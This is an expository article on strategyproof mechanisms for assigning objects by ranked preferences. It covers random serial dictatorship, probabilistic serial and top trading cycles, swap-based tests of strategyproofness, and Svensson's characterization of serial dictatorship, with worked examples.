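# Strategyproof mechanisms for assigning objects by ranked preferences: what the characterizations say, with and without capacities

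## The assignment problem and the properties asked of a mechanism

An assignment problem is the task of giving indivisible objects to people, called agents, who have private preferences over them and pay nothing. For example, a city may have to place families in public housing, teachers in schools or small children in daycare centres. In each case an organiser asks the agents to rank the objects and then applies a fixed rule, called a mechanism, that turns the reported rankings into an assignment. Under some mechanisms, an agent can get an object she prefers by reporting a false ranking. A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can ever do this. Agents then need not guess what the others will report, and the organiser can treat the reports as truthful.

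The economic study of the problem with unknown preferences goes back to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*. In their model, agents reveal how strongly they prefer one object to another, and each agent spends a budget on probability shares of objects in an artificial market. The outcome is efficient and free of envy, but Cho (2013), in *Probabilistic Assignment*, points out that the mechanism is not strategyproof. Most later work follows Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, and collects only rankings. Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2024), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, give two reasons for this. People have trouble stating their full preferences over lotteries, and under certain regularity conditions an incentive-compatible mechanism can use only the rankings.

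### The model

There are n agents and m objects. An object's capacity is the number of identical copies of it, and unit capacity means one copy. Each agent ranks all the objects without ties, receives exactly one, and cares only about the object she receives. A profile is a list of rankings, one for each agent.

A deterministic mechanism selects one assignment within the capacities for each profile. A random mechanism selects a table of probabilities for each profile, with one row per agent and one column per object. Every row sums to 1, and no column sums to more than the object's capacity. Mennle and Seuken (2014) use such tables in *Partial Strategyproofness*, relying on the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem and its extensions, which guarantee that every such table can be produced by a lottery over deterministic assignments.

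Different lotteries can produce the same table of probabilities. Suppose three agents all rank three objects in the same way. A uniform draw from all six possible assignments gives each agent a one-third chance of each object. So does a uniform draw from just three: a starting assignment and the two that result from passing every object one or two places around a circle of agents. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, call mechanisms that always produce the same table welfare equivalent, and study the tables. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, studies the lotteries themselves, and some of his conditions have no counterpart for tables.

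In many applications an agent may end up with nothing, or may prefer an option of her own to some of the objects. The model accommodates this with a dummy object that has as many copies as there are agents, so it never runs out. Basteck considers one version in which agents may rank the dummy anywhere, which makes every object below it unacceptable, and another in which they must all rank it last. Ben Zaquen and Holzman also require all agents to rank it last. A theorem proved for one set of permitted rankings need not hold for the other. Because the dummy has several copies, a theorem that assumes unit capacity does not automatically cover a problem with an outside option.

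### Four procedures

In a serial dictatorship, agents choose one after another in a fixed order, and each takes her favourite among the objects that still have a copy left. The organiser can run it from the submitted rankings alone. Random serial dictatorship (RSD), which much of the literature calls random priority, draws the order uniformly at random. Amsterdam uses RSD to assign students to secondary schools.

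Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed the probabilistic serial mechanism, or PS, as an alternative to RSD. PS works as if each object were a loaf of bread whose size equals its capacity. From time 0 to time 1, every agent eats one unit of bread per unit of time, starting with her favourite loaf. When a loaf runs out, the agents who were eating it move on to their best remaining one. An agent's probability of receiving an object is the amount of its loaf she has eaten.

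David Gale devised the top trading cycles procedure, and Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published it in 1974. In its simplest form, each agent starts with one object, either because she already owns it, like a tenant's current home, or because the designer assigned it to her. Every agent points to the owner of her favourite object, possibly herself. Since the number of agents is finite and each points to someone, there must be at least one cycle. Each agent in a cycle takes the object of the agent she points to and leaves. The others then repeat the process with the remaining objects.

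### The procedures at work on one profile

Suppose three agents are to be assigned three objects, a, b and c, with one copy of each. Agent 1 ranks them a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. Mennle and Seuken use this profile to introduce their analysis of PS. Under serial dictatorship, the six possible orders of the agents give the following assignments.

| Order of choice | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
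|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | a | b | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | a | b | c |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

RSD gives each order probability 1/6, so we can find each agent's probability of getting each object by counting down the columns. For example, agent 1 gets a in five of the six orders, so with probability 5/6.

Under PS, agent 1 eats a alone until time 1/2 while agents 2 and 3 share b, which then runs out. Agent 2 moves to a, where half of the object is left, and agent 3 moves to c. Agents 1 and 2 finish a at time 3/4, and all three agents then eat c until time 1. The two mechanisms give the following probabilities, in the order a, b, c.

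| | RSD | PS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | (5/6, 0, 1/6) | (3/4, 0, 1/4) |
| Agent 2 | (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) |
| Agent 3 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |

Only three assignments occur in the list of orders, and a lottery over the same three produces the PS table. Both mechanisms give probability 1/2 to the assignment of a, b, c to agents 1, 2, 3. RSD gives 1/3 to the assignment a, c, b and 1/6 to c, a, b, while PS gives 1/4 to each. Compared with RSD, PS therefore moves a 1/12 chance of object a from agent 1 to agent 2, whose chance of getting her last choice, c, falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

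For top trading cycles, suppose that agent 1 owns b, agent 2 owns a and agent 3 owns c. Agents 1 and 2 point to each other, so they swap objects and leave. Agent 3, who had pointed to agent 1, keeps c.

### Comparing lotteries when only rankings are known

A ranking settles which of two objects an agent prefers. It does not always settle which of two lotteries she prefers. Someone who ranks a, b, c may or may not trade b for an even chance of a or c; that depends on whether she values b at more than the midpoint between the other two. Stochastic dominance is the comparison that rankings alone can support. Write a lottery as x = (x₁, …, xₘ), where x₁ is the probability of the agent's favourite object, x₂ that of her second choice, and so on down. Lottery x stochastically dominates lottery y if

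x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ y₁ + … + yₖ for every k from 1 to m.

In words, x gives at least as high a chance of a top choice, of a top-two choice, and so on for every k.

This inequality holds exactly when every agent with that ranking, whatever her utilities, expects at least as much from x as from y. To see why, let her utilities be u₁ > u₂ > … > uₘ, and write Xₖ and Yₖ for the chances of a top-k object under the two lotteries. Rearranging the sums gives

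expected utility of x − expected utility of y = (u₁ − u₂)(X₁ − Y₁) + (u₂ − u₃)(X₂ − Y₂) + … + (uₘ₋₁ − uₘ)(Xₘ₋₁ − Yₘ₋₁).

The last sums Xₘ and Yₘ both equal 1, so they cancel. The utility gaps are all positive, so if x dominates y, no term is negative and x is at least as good as y. If the inequality fails at some k, the kth term is negative. For an agent with a large gap between her kth and next choices and tiny gaps elsewhere, this term outweighs the rest, and she prefers y.

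A random mechanism is strategyproof if, for every agent and whatever the others report, the lottery from her true ranking stochastically dominates the lottery from any other ranking she could submit. By the equivalence just shown, this means that reporting truthfully maximizes her expected utility for every utility function consistent with her ranking. A mechanism can fail this condition even if no false report leads to a dominating lottery, because many pairs of lotteries are incomparable. If a false report leads to a lottery incomparable with the truthful one, some agent with that ranking would prefer it. For deterministic mechanisms, the definition reduces to the requirement that no false report gets an agent an object she likes better.

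Serial dictatorship is strategyproof, because an agent's report has no influence on what is left when her turn comes, and reporting truthfully gets her the best remaining object. RSD is also strategyproof, because truthful reporting is best under each order and therefore under the average of the orders. The Boston mechanism, which many school systems use, is not strategyproof. It fills seats with first choices before it looks at second choices, so a student who misses her first choice may find her second one already full, when listing it first would have secured a seat. PS is not strategyproof either, since agent 1 in the profile above gains from putting b first if she values it nearly as much as a.

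### Efficiency, equal treatment, neutrality and non-bossiness

An assignment is Pareto efficient if no reassignment helps someone and hurts no one. At the profile above, giving b to agent 1, a to agent 2 and c to agent 3 is inefficient, because agents 1 and 2 would both prefer to swap. Every serial dictatorship is Pareto efficient. The first agent has her favourite object, so a reassignment that hurts no one must leave her with it, and the same then holds for each later agent in turn.

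A random mechanism is ex-post efficient if it is a lottery over Pareto efficient assignments, as RSD is. A table of probabilities is ex-post efficient if some such lottery produces it, even if a lottery that includes inefficient assignments produces the same table. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank four objects a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, c, d. Drawing uniformly from all 24 assignments gives everyone a quarter chance of each object, but sometimes gives b to agent 1 and a to agent 3, who would both rather swap. The same table results if a coin flip decides which pair, 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, receives a and b in random order, while the other pair receives c and d in random order. Every outcome of this second lottery is efficient. But all four agents would do better if 1 and 2 had a half chance of a each, 3 and 4 had a half chance of b each, and everyone kept a quarter chance of c and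 of d. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a table ordinally efficient when no other table stochastically dominates it in this way. PS always meets this stronger condition, but RSD sometimes fails it.

Equal treatment of equals is a modest fairness condition that requires agents who report the same ranking to get the same probabilities. Serial dictatorship and all other deterministic mechanisms violate it when two agents want the same single apartment. RSD satisfies it because swapping two agents' places in any order gives an equally likely order. Basteck uses a stronger version that concerns whole assignments. If two agents have identical rankings, swapping their objects must give an equally likely assignment. The lottery over three rotations described earlier satisfies the condition on probabilities but not this stronger one. Anonymity also strengthens equal treatment, by covering agents with different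 rankings. It requires that renaming the agents only renames them in the outcome.

Neutrality is the corresponding condition for objects. It requires that renaming the objects in all reports renames them in the outcome and changes nothing else. Serial dictatorship is neutral because agents choose by their rankings, whatever the objects are called. Top trading cycles with the ownership assumed above is not neutral. If everyone ranks a, b, c, agent 2 keeps a. If a and b swap places in every report, neutrality would give agent 2 object b, but agent 1 owns b and keeps it. A school's priority for children who live nearby also breaks neutrality, because the priority is tied to that school wherever anyone ranks it.

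A mechanism is non-bossy if no agent can change anyone else's object without changing her own. Suppose agent 1 always takes her favourite object, and then agent 2 chooses next if agent 1 ranked b above c, and agent 3 chooses next otherwise. At the profile above, agent 1 gets a in either case, but she can move b from agent 2 to agent 3 by swapping b and c at the bottom of her list, so the mechanism is bossy. It is also Pareto efficient and strategyproof, since agent 1 always gets her favourite and the other two agents cannot influence the order.

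Non-bossiness is harder to justify. Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein introduced the property in 1981 with an example in which one agent's preferences decide which of two others receives everything, while she never gets anything. Thomson's *Non-bossiness* (2014) reviews the justifications economists have offered since and finds most of them unconvincing. Agents in this model care only about their own objects, so an agent gains nothing from changing what others receive. Agent 2 might pay agent 1 to keep b above c, but non-bossiness alone does not rule out such deals. Thomson concludes that the property's main merit is technical, because it makes classes of mechanisms manageable enough to describe.

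### What a characterization is

Theorists call the properties above axioms. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, describe an axiom as a property defended on normative grounds and stated in precise mathematical terms. This description fits strategyproofness better than non-bossiness. A characterization is a theorem stating that a mechanism has certain properties if and only if it belongs to a named class. An impossibility theorem is the case where that class is empty.

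Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, shows that when nobody owns the objects at the outset, a mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. Checking that serial dictatorships have these three properties is routine. The "only if" half is the more substantial result because it excludes every other mechanism. With three agents and three objects, there are 216 preference profiles and six possible assignments for each, which makes 6²¹⁶ deterministic mechanisms, a number with 169 digits. Only six of them have all three properties, one for each order of the agents.

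By this theorem, any deterministic mechanism that is not a serial dictatorship lacks at least one of the three properties, so someone who proposes such a mechanism can then ask which it lacks and whether the loss matters. This holds only within the theorem's model. Schummer and Serizawa (2019), in *The Role of Characterizations in Market Design*, observe that real markets add their own constraints and aims to the abstract problem, and they discuss how far research on such markets should make characterizations its main goal.

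A good characterization also has no superfluous axioms, a requirement called independence that Thomson (2001) discusses in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*. The usual check is to drop one property at a time and look for a mechanism outside the class that satisfies the others. For example, top trading cycles with fixed owners shows that Svensson's theorem needs neutrality. This mechanism is strategyproof and non-bossy, but it is not a serial dictatorship because whoever owns an object has first claim to it.

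## Checking strategyproofness one swap at a time

Checking from the definition that a mechanism is strategyproof means comparing the lottery an agent gets by reporting each true ranking with the lottery she would get from every other ranking. Each true ranking has 23 possible misreports with four objects and 3,628,799 with ten. *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?* (Carroll 2012) studies when it is enough to rule out small misreports. For rankings, if no agent can ever gain by swapping two adjacent objects in her ranking, no agent can gain by any misreport. There are three such swaps in a ranking of four objects and nine in a ranking of ten.

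The check must still cover every ranking and every list of reports by the others. Suppose a mechanism gives an agent object b if she reports a, b, c or either ranking one adjacent swap away (b, a, c or a, c, b), but gives her a if she reports c, a, b. If her true ranking is a, b, c, neither swap helps her, yet she gets her favourite object by reporting c, a, b. Checking the ranking a, c, b reveals the problem, because an agent with that true ranking gets a instead of b by swapping a and c.

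### Why adjacent swaps are enough

Carroll works with utilities and holds the other agents' reports fixed. Let u be the agent's true utilities, and let v be utilities that fit a false ranking. As α runs from 0 to 1, the ranking that fits the mixture w = (1 − α)u + αv starts as the true one and ends as the false one, changing whenever the utilities of two objects cross. If several pairs cross at the same moment, a slight change in v separates the crossings, so we can assume that the ranking changes by one adjacent swap at a time.

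Consider two successive rankings on this path. Choose a mixture w₁, at α₁, that fits the earlier ranking and a mixture w₂, at α₂ > α₁, that fits the later one. Let L₁ and L₂ be the lotteries from reporting these rankings, and write w·L for the expected utility of lottery L. Since no adjacent swap helps anyone,

w₁·(L₁ − L₂) ≥ 0 and w₂·(L₂ − L₁) ≥ 0.

Multiply the left inequality by α₂ and the right one by α₁, and add them. Because α₂w₁ − α₁w₂ = (α₂ − α₁)u, the result is

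(α₂ − α₁) u·(L₁ − L₂) ≥ 0.

So an agent with true utilities u likes L₁ at least as much as L₂, even if neither ranking is hers. Adding up these inequalities along the path shows that she likes the truthful lottery at least as much as the one she gets from reporting the false ranking.

The argument requires that agents may submit every ranking on the path. They can when all rankings are allowed, and also when agents must rank a dummy object last. The argument can fail under more unusual restrictions. Suppose that agents may submit only the rankings a, b, c, d; b, a, c, d; and d, b, a, c. Suppose also that these reports give an agent the lotteries (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), respectively, with probabilities listed in the order a, b, c, d. An agent never gains by reporting a ranking next to her own in this list. But an agent who ranks a, b, c, d can double her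 chance of a by reporting d, b, a, c. The argument does not apply because b, a, c, d and d, b, a, c are three swaps apart and agents may not submit the rankings in between.

Shin Sato independently reached the same conclusion about adjacent swaps, but only for deterministic mechanisms. Carroll points out that in any characterization that allows all rankings, the condition on swaps can replace strategyproofness without changing the class of mechanisms. An organiser therefore gains no additional mechanisms by assuming that agents consider at most a single swap, or by detecting and punishing reports that are far from the truth. Carroll also notes that if a mechanism is easy to compute but not strategyproof, an agent can in some situations find a profitable lie by trying each swap in turn.

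### Three conditions on a swap

Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Characterizing and Relaxing Strategyproofness of One-sided Matching Mechanisms*, an early version of *Partial Strategyproofness*, turn the check into three conditions on probabilities. Let R be a ranking in which a is directly above b, and let R′ be the same ranking with a and b swapped. Holding the other agents' reports fixed, let p(x) be an agent's probability of getting object x if she reports R, and p′(x) her probability if she reports R′.

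- Swap monotonicity: either p′(x) = p(x) for every object x, or p′(a) < p(a) and p′(b) > p(b).
- Upper invariance: p′(x) = p(x) for every x that stands above a in R.
- Lower invariance: p′(x) = p(x) for every x that stands below b in R.

A mechanism has one of these properties if the condition holds for every agent, all reports of the others and every adjacent swap. Mennle and Seuken proved that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it has all three properties, whatever the capacities.

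For the "only if" half, suppose that the mechanism is strategyproof and that a is in place k of R, so b is in place k + 1. For every j other than k, the top j objects are the same set under R and R′. An agent with true ranking R must be at least as likely to get an object from this set by reporting R as by reporting R′, and the reverse holds for an agent with true ranking R′, so the two chances are equal. The probability of getting the object in place j is the chance of getting a top-j object minus the chance of getting a top-(j − 1) object, so every object except a and b keeps its probability. This gives upper and lower invariance.

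It follows that a and b together also keep their total probability. For j = k, the top objects under R are a and everything above it. An agent with true ranking R must be at least as likely to get one of these by telling the truth as by swapping a and b. The objects above a keep their probabilities, so p(a) ≥ p′(a). If p(a) = p′(a), b keeps its probability as well and the lottery is the same. If p(a) > p′(a), b gains what a loses. Either way, the mechanism is swap monotonic.

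For the "if" half, suppose that the three conditions hold. By upper and lower invariance, the swap can only move probability between a and b, and by swap monotonicity any such move is from a to b. An agent who truly ranks a above b would thus exchange some chance of a for an equal chance of b, with all other probabilities unchanged. The truthful lottery stochastically dominates the other, so no adjacent swap helps, and by Carroll's result no other misreport does either.

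The proof also shows that the conditions overlap. Once upper and lower invariance hold, swap monotonicity amounts to the single inequality p′(a) ≤ p(a).

### Applying the test

In the earlier profile, agent 1 ranks a, b, c; agent 2 ranks b, a, c; and agent 3 ranks b, c, a. If agent 1 swaps her top two objects and reports b, a, c, her probabilities of receiving a, b, and c, in that order, change as follows.

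| | Reporting a, b, c | Reporting b, a, c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | (5/6, 0, 1/6) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | (−1/3, +1/3, 0) |
| PS | (3/4, 0, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | (−1/4, +1/3, −1/12) |

Under RSD, the swap moves a probability of 1/3 from a to b and leaves c unchanged, as the theorem requires. Under PS, it raises agent 1's chance of b by 1/3 but lowers her chance of a by only 1/4, and the difference comes from her chance of c. After the swap, all three agents start by eating b, which runs out at time 1/3. Agents 1 and 2 then share a until time 5/6, so agent 1 eats c for only the last sixth of the time instead of the last quarter. This violates lower invariance, so PS is not strategyproof. Agent 1 gains from the misreport if her utility for b is more than three quarters of the way from her utility for c to her utility for a.

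A single failed swap is enough to reject a mechanism, but accepting one requires an argument that covers every swap at every profile. For RSD, under a fixed order of agents, swapping a and b in an agent's ranking changes her choice only if a was her best remaining object and b is also left, and then she gets b instead of a. All three conditions therefore hold for each order, and averaging over the orders preserves them.

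PS is swap monotonic and upper invariant at every profile, so lower invariance is the only condition it fails. Mennle and Seuken call mechanisms that satisfy these two conditions partially strategyproof. Swap monotonicity by itself guarantees much less. In an example from Mennle and Seuken, an agent's chances of getting a, b, c and d, in that order, are (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) if she reports a, b, c, d and (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) if she reports a, c, b, d. The swap lowers her chance of b and raises her chance of c, as swap monotonicity allows. But it also raises her chance of a from 0 to 1/2 and lowers her chance of d from 1/2 to 0, so upper invariance fails at a and lower invariance fails at d. If her true ranking is a, b, c, d, the false report gives her a lottery that stochastically dominates the truthful one, so she gains whatever her utilities are.

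When agents may rank an outside option anywhere and never receive an object they rank below it, upper invariance is essentially equivalent to requiring that no agent can gain by cutting her list short, that is, by claiming that some acceptable objects are worse than the outside option. RSD, PS, top trading cycles and the Boston mechanism all satisfy upper invariance.

The Boston mechanism fails swap monotonicity. Suppose there are four objects with one copy each, a lottery breaks ties, agents 1, 2 and 3 rank a first and b second, and agent 4 ranks c first. If agent 1 reports a, b, c, d, she gets a, b and d with probability 1/3 each. If she reports a, c, b, d instead and loses the draw for a, she applies for c, which agent 4 already holds, while the other loser takes b. She therefore gets a with probability 1/3 and d with probability 2/3. Moving c up removes her chance of b without giving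 her any chance of c. An agent whose true ranking is a, c, b, d therefore gains by reporting a, b, c, d, and unlike agent 1 under PS, she gains whatever her utilities are.

The conditions also help describe mechanisms that are not strategyproof. Demeulemeester and Pereyra (2026), in *Rawlsian Assignments*, propose a rule for housing cooperatives in Uruguay, whose members want to avoid very unequal outcomes. The rule minimizes the largest chance that any family gets its last choice, then the second largest, and so on. It then does the same for the chance of getting one of the two lowest choices. The rule is not strategyproof, but it satisfies a group version of lower invariance: if some agents reorder only their higher-ranked objects, no agent's chances of low-ranked objects change. RSD lacks this property. When agent 1 swaps a and b in the example above, her own chance of c stays at 1/6,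 but agent 2's falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The group version covers an agent's effect on her own chances, so the Rawlsian rule is lower invariant. Since it is not strategyproof, by the theorem it must fail swap monotonicity or upper invariance.

### The origin in voting theory

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gave an earlier decomposition of this kind for voting rules. In these rules, each voter ranks the alternatives, the rankings determine a probability for each alternative, and a lottery picks one for everybody. A rule is localized if a voter who changes her ballot but keeps the same set of alternatives at the top, in any order, does not change that set's total probability. A rule is non-perverse if moving an alternative up one place on a ballot never lowers its probability. Gibbard proved that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is localized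 and non-perverse.

He also showed that a rule is localized exactly when an adjacent swap leaves the probability of every alternative other than the two swapped unchanged. Localizedness corresponds to both upper and lower invariance, and non-perversity corresponds to the inequality that swap monotonicity adds to them. The result carries over to assignment because it concerns one voter at a time, and with the other reports fixed, a voter and an agent in an assignment problem both face a function from rankings to lotteries.

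Gibbard's proof needs no mixtures of utilities. He turns the true ranking into the false one by moving the false favourite to the top one place at a time, then the false second choice to second place, and so on. For example, to get from a, b, c to c, b, a, c moves past b and then past a, and finally b moves past a. Each swap lifts an object over one that the voter truly prefers. By the two conditions, it can only shift probability from a better object to a worse one, so the voter cannot gain by reporting a false ranking. Carroll acknowledges this precedent for his own method. Voting theorists still argue this way. For instance, a proof in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) compares profiles that differ only in one voter's swap of x and y, and uses the fact that a third alternative must have the same probability in both.

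Gibbard went on to show that every strategyproof voting rule is a probability mixture of rules of two kinds: those in which a single voter's ballot determines the outcome, and those in which only two fixed alternatives can win. He pointed out that this description fails when voters can be indifferent between alternatives. His counterexample is a serial dictatorship, in which a second voter, the "prime henchman", chooses among the dictator's favourites. The description therefore cannot be applied to assignment problems by treating each complete assignment as an alternative, because an agent who cares only about her own object is indifferent between all assignments that give her the same one.

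### Deterministic mechanisms

For deterministic mechanisms, swap monotonicity is equivalent to strategyproofness. If an agent moves b from just below a to just above it and her object changes, swap monotonicity requires that her probability of a falls and her probability of b rises. Since every probability is 0 or 1, she must have had a before the swap and have b after it. No other object is involved, so the two invariance conditions also hold. A deterministic mechanism is therefore strategyproof if and only if any agent who swaps two neighbouring objects in her ranking either keeps her object or goes from the one she moved down to the one she moved up.

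Suppose a mechanism gives as many agents as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second choice, and breaks ties in favour of the agent with the highest number. At the running profile, two agents can get their first choices, either 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. In the first case agent 3 gets c, her second choice, and in the second case agent 2 gets c, her last choice. The mechanism therefore gives a to agent 1, b to agent 2 and c to agent 3. If agent 3 swaps c and a in her report, so that it reads b, a, c, the two options tie and the tie-break gives her b. Swapping c and a has moved her from c to b, so the mechanism fails the test.

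### Rankings with ties

Everything so far assumes strict rankings, but some applications let agents rank objects as tied. Mennle and Seuken (2020), in *An Axiomatic Decomposition of Strategyproofness for Ordinal Mechanism with Indifferences*, extend the theorem to this case. A report is then an ordered list of groups, and the agent is indifferent between the objects within a group. Instead of swaps, they use separations, each of which splits one group into an upper and a lower part and leaves the other groups unchanged.

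The conditions now concern the total probability of each group. When the agent splits a group in two, the total for every other group must stay the same, the total for the upper part must not fall, and the total for the lower part must not rise. A mechanism is strategyproof if and only if it meets these conditions at every split. For example, if an agent who has ranked a first, with b and c tied behind it, puts b above c, her chance of a must not change and probability can only move from c to b. The mechanism may redistribute probability freely within a group that remains tied, because the agent is indifferent among its objects.

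The proof again follows a line of mixed utilities from the true report to the false one. The line passes through tied rankings, and at each step some groups of tied objects split or merge. One can break these changes down into single separations. As with strict rankings, the monotonicity condition is enough when the mechanism is deterministic. The saving is larger than with strict rankings, because ties add many possible reports. Four objects have 75 possible rankings when ties are allowed, so each true ranking has 74 misreports. An agent who is indifferent between all four objects can make only 14 separations, and an agent with any other ranking can make fewer.

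### Strategyproofness as a set of linear constraints

Mennle and Seuken also recommend their conditions for automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for the best mechanism with given properties. The designer treats every probability at every profile as an unknown and writes the properties as linear equations and inequalities. A linear programming solver then maximizes an objective, such as the expected number of agents who get their first choice. Swap monotonicity is an either-or condition, so it does not fit this format as stated. But given the two invariance conditions, it reduces to p′(a) ≤ p(a), so strategyproofness becomes one inequality and m − 2 equations for each swap.

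With three agents and three objects, there are 216 profiles with nine probabilities each, or 1,944 unknowns. The definition of strategyproofness gives 6,480 inequalities, while the three conditions give 648 equations and 648 inequalities, one of each for every swap. With four agents and four objects, the number of constraints falls from about 92 million to about 6 million, which is still very large. The theorem reduces the number of misreports to check at each profile but not the number of profiles, which is (m!)ⁿ for n agents and m objects. Beyond very small cases, a designer has to use symmetry, for instance by requiring anonymity and neutrality, so that the probabilities at one profile determine those at many others.

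The theorem also does not list the mechanisms that satisfy its three conditions. A mechanism that ignores all reports and gives every agent an equal chance of every object satisfies them trivially. Serial dictatorship, RSD and any fixed mixture of strategyproof mechanisms satisfy them too. The conditions restrict how an agent's probabilities depend on her own report, while the capacities link the probabilities of different agents. For three agents and three objects, the strategyproof mechanisms are the solutions of the 1,296 constraints above that also respect the capacities, and describing these solutions is a separate problem.

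## When serial dictatorship is the only deterministic choice

Svensson proved that a deterministic mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. The theorem holds when every object has one copy, there are at least as many objects as agents, every agent must receive an object, and agents may submit any strict ranking. The "only if" half has a short, three-step proof.

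### Step 1: strategyproofness and non-bossiness combined

A mechanism is monotonic if the assignment stays the same whenever rankings change but every object an agent ranked below her assigned object is still below it. The objects she ranked above it may move freely, and those below it may be reordered as long as they stay below.

A mechanism is group strategyproof if no group of agents can misreport together so that at least one member gets a better object and none gets a worse one. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (Feng and Coreno, 2026) lists the standard fact that a mechanism is group strategyproof exactly when it is strategyproof and non-bossy, and exactly when it is monotonic.

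We can show that a strategyproof and non-bossy mechanism is monotonic by changing the reports one agent at a time. Suppose an agent who has x submits a new ranking that keeps every object that was below x below it, and she then receives a different object y. If y was above x in her old ranking, an agent with that ranking gains by submitting the new one. If y was below x, it is still below x, and an agent with the new ranking gains by submitting the old one. Strategyproofness rules out both cases, so the agent keeps x. By non-bossiness, everyone else's object stays the same, and the argument can be repeated for the next agent.

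Next, suppose that some group can gain by misreporting to a monotonic mechanism. Let each member instead submit a third ranking, whose first choice is the object she gets when the group misreports and whose second choice is the object she gets under the true rankings. Compared with the misreport, this only raises the objects that the members receive, so by monotonicity the assignment stays the same. Compared with the true rankings, the only object now above a member's truthful object is one she already preferred to it, so monotonicity also requires the truthful assignment. The mechanism cannot select both assignments, so no group can gain.

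Finally, group strategyproofness implies strategyproofness, because a group can have just one member. It also implies non-bossiness. Suppose an agent could change someone else's object by switching between two reports that give her the same object. The other agent prefers the outcome of one of these reports. If the first agent's true ranking is the other report, the two can gain as a group: she misreports, the other agent gets a better object, and she keeps the same one.

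None of these arguments depends on how many copies the objects have, so the equivalence also holds for larger capacities.

### Steps 2 and 3: from a shared ranking to every profile

Suppose that all agents submit the same ranking and that the mechanism leaves an object unused while someone receives a worse one. Then some unused object a is ranked directly above an assigned object b. Let every agent swap a and b. The agent who has b now ranks it higher, and every other agent still ranks the same objects below their own, so by monotonicity the assignment does not change. But the new profile is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so by neutrality the agent who had b must now receive a, a contradiction. Therefore n agents with a shared ranking always receive its top n objects.

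The agents' order is also the same for every shared ranking. Renaming the objects turns any shared ranking into any other, so by neutrality the same agent receives the best object under every shared ranking, and likewise for the second-best object and the rest. We call the agent who receives the kth-best object the kth agent.

Now take any profile and run the serial dictatorship with this order. Let xₖ be the kth agent's pick. If everyone submitted the shared ranking x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, followed by the remaining objects, the mechanism would give xₖ to the kth agent. The objects below xₖ in this ranking were all available when the kth agent chose xₖ, so they are also below xₖ in her actual ranking. By monotonicity, the assignment therefore stays the same when every agent switches from the shared ranking to her actual one. The mechanism thus agrees with the serial dictatorship at every profile.

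In the running profile, agent 1 ranks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks b, c, a. Suppose the order is 3, 1, 2. Agent 3 picks b, agent 1 picks a and agent 2 gets c, so the shared ranking is b, a, c. Every object below an agent's assigned object in the shared ranking must also be below it in her actual ranking. This holds for agent 3, who ranks b first, and for agent 1, who ranks a above c. It holds for agent 2 whatever her ranking, because c is last in the shared ranking.

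The theorem does not assume Pareto efficiency, but the three properties imply it. *Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains* (2015) contains a similar derivation for agents who each receive a bundle with one item from each of several categories. Other changes to the model break the theorem:

- With several copies of an object, two agents can pick the same one, so their picks no longer fill separate places in a shared ranking, and other mechanisms qualify.
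- If agents receive several objects each, serial-quota mechanisms also have the three properties, as Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, point out. In these mechanisms, each agent in turn picks a predetermined number of objects.
- If the agents own the objects at the outset and must not end up worse off, a second theorem by Svensson leads to top trading cycles instead.

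In Svensson's model, the designer chooses only the order in which agents pick. Hamdan (2026), in *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, studies this choice when each object has its own priority ranking of the agents, such as a school that favours nearby children. An agent has justified envy if she prefers someone else's object and has a higher priority for it. If all agents rank the objects the same way, every such ranking is equally likely, and each object has one copy, then the Kemeny ranking of the priorities minimizes the expected number of cases of justified envy. This is the order that disagrees least with the objects' priority rankings, counting one disagreement each time an object ranks a pair of agents the opposite way. If any of the three assumptions fails, the best order is a weighted version of the Kemeny ranking.

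### What each axiom excludes

Without strategyproofness, serial dictatorship is no longer the only choice. The mechanism from the last section that maximizes the number of first choices, then of second choices, and so on, is also neutral and non-bossy. It is neutral because it uses only the objects' places in the rankings. It is non-bossy because, if an agent changes her report but keeps her object, the counts for all assignments that give her this object change by the same amount, so the best of them is still the best. But it is not strategyproof, since agent 3 can gain by misreporting, as the swap test showed.

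Without neutrality, a mechanism can let agents own objects, as in top trading cycles, or let the choosing order depend on what earlier agents take. Suppose agent 1 chooses first, agent 2 goes next if agent 1 takes object a, and agent 3 goes next otherwise. This mechanism is strategyproof, and it is non-bossy because agent 1 can change the order only by taking a different object. It is not neutral because the order depends on who gets object a in particular.

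Without non-bossiness, agent 1's ranking of her lower choices can determine the order in which the other agents choose, as in the bossy example from the first section. But that rule refers to b and c by name, so it also violates neutrality and cannot show that Svensson's theorem requires non-bossiness. The same is true of any rule that varies the order based only on agent 1's ranking. Renaming the objects can turn any of her possible rankings into any other, so a neutral mechanism must use the same order for all of them.

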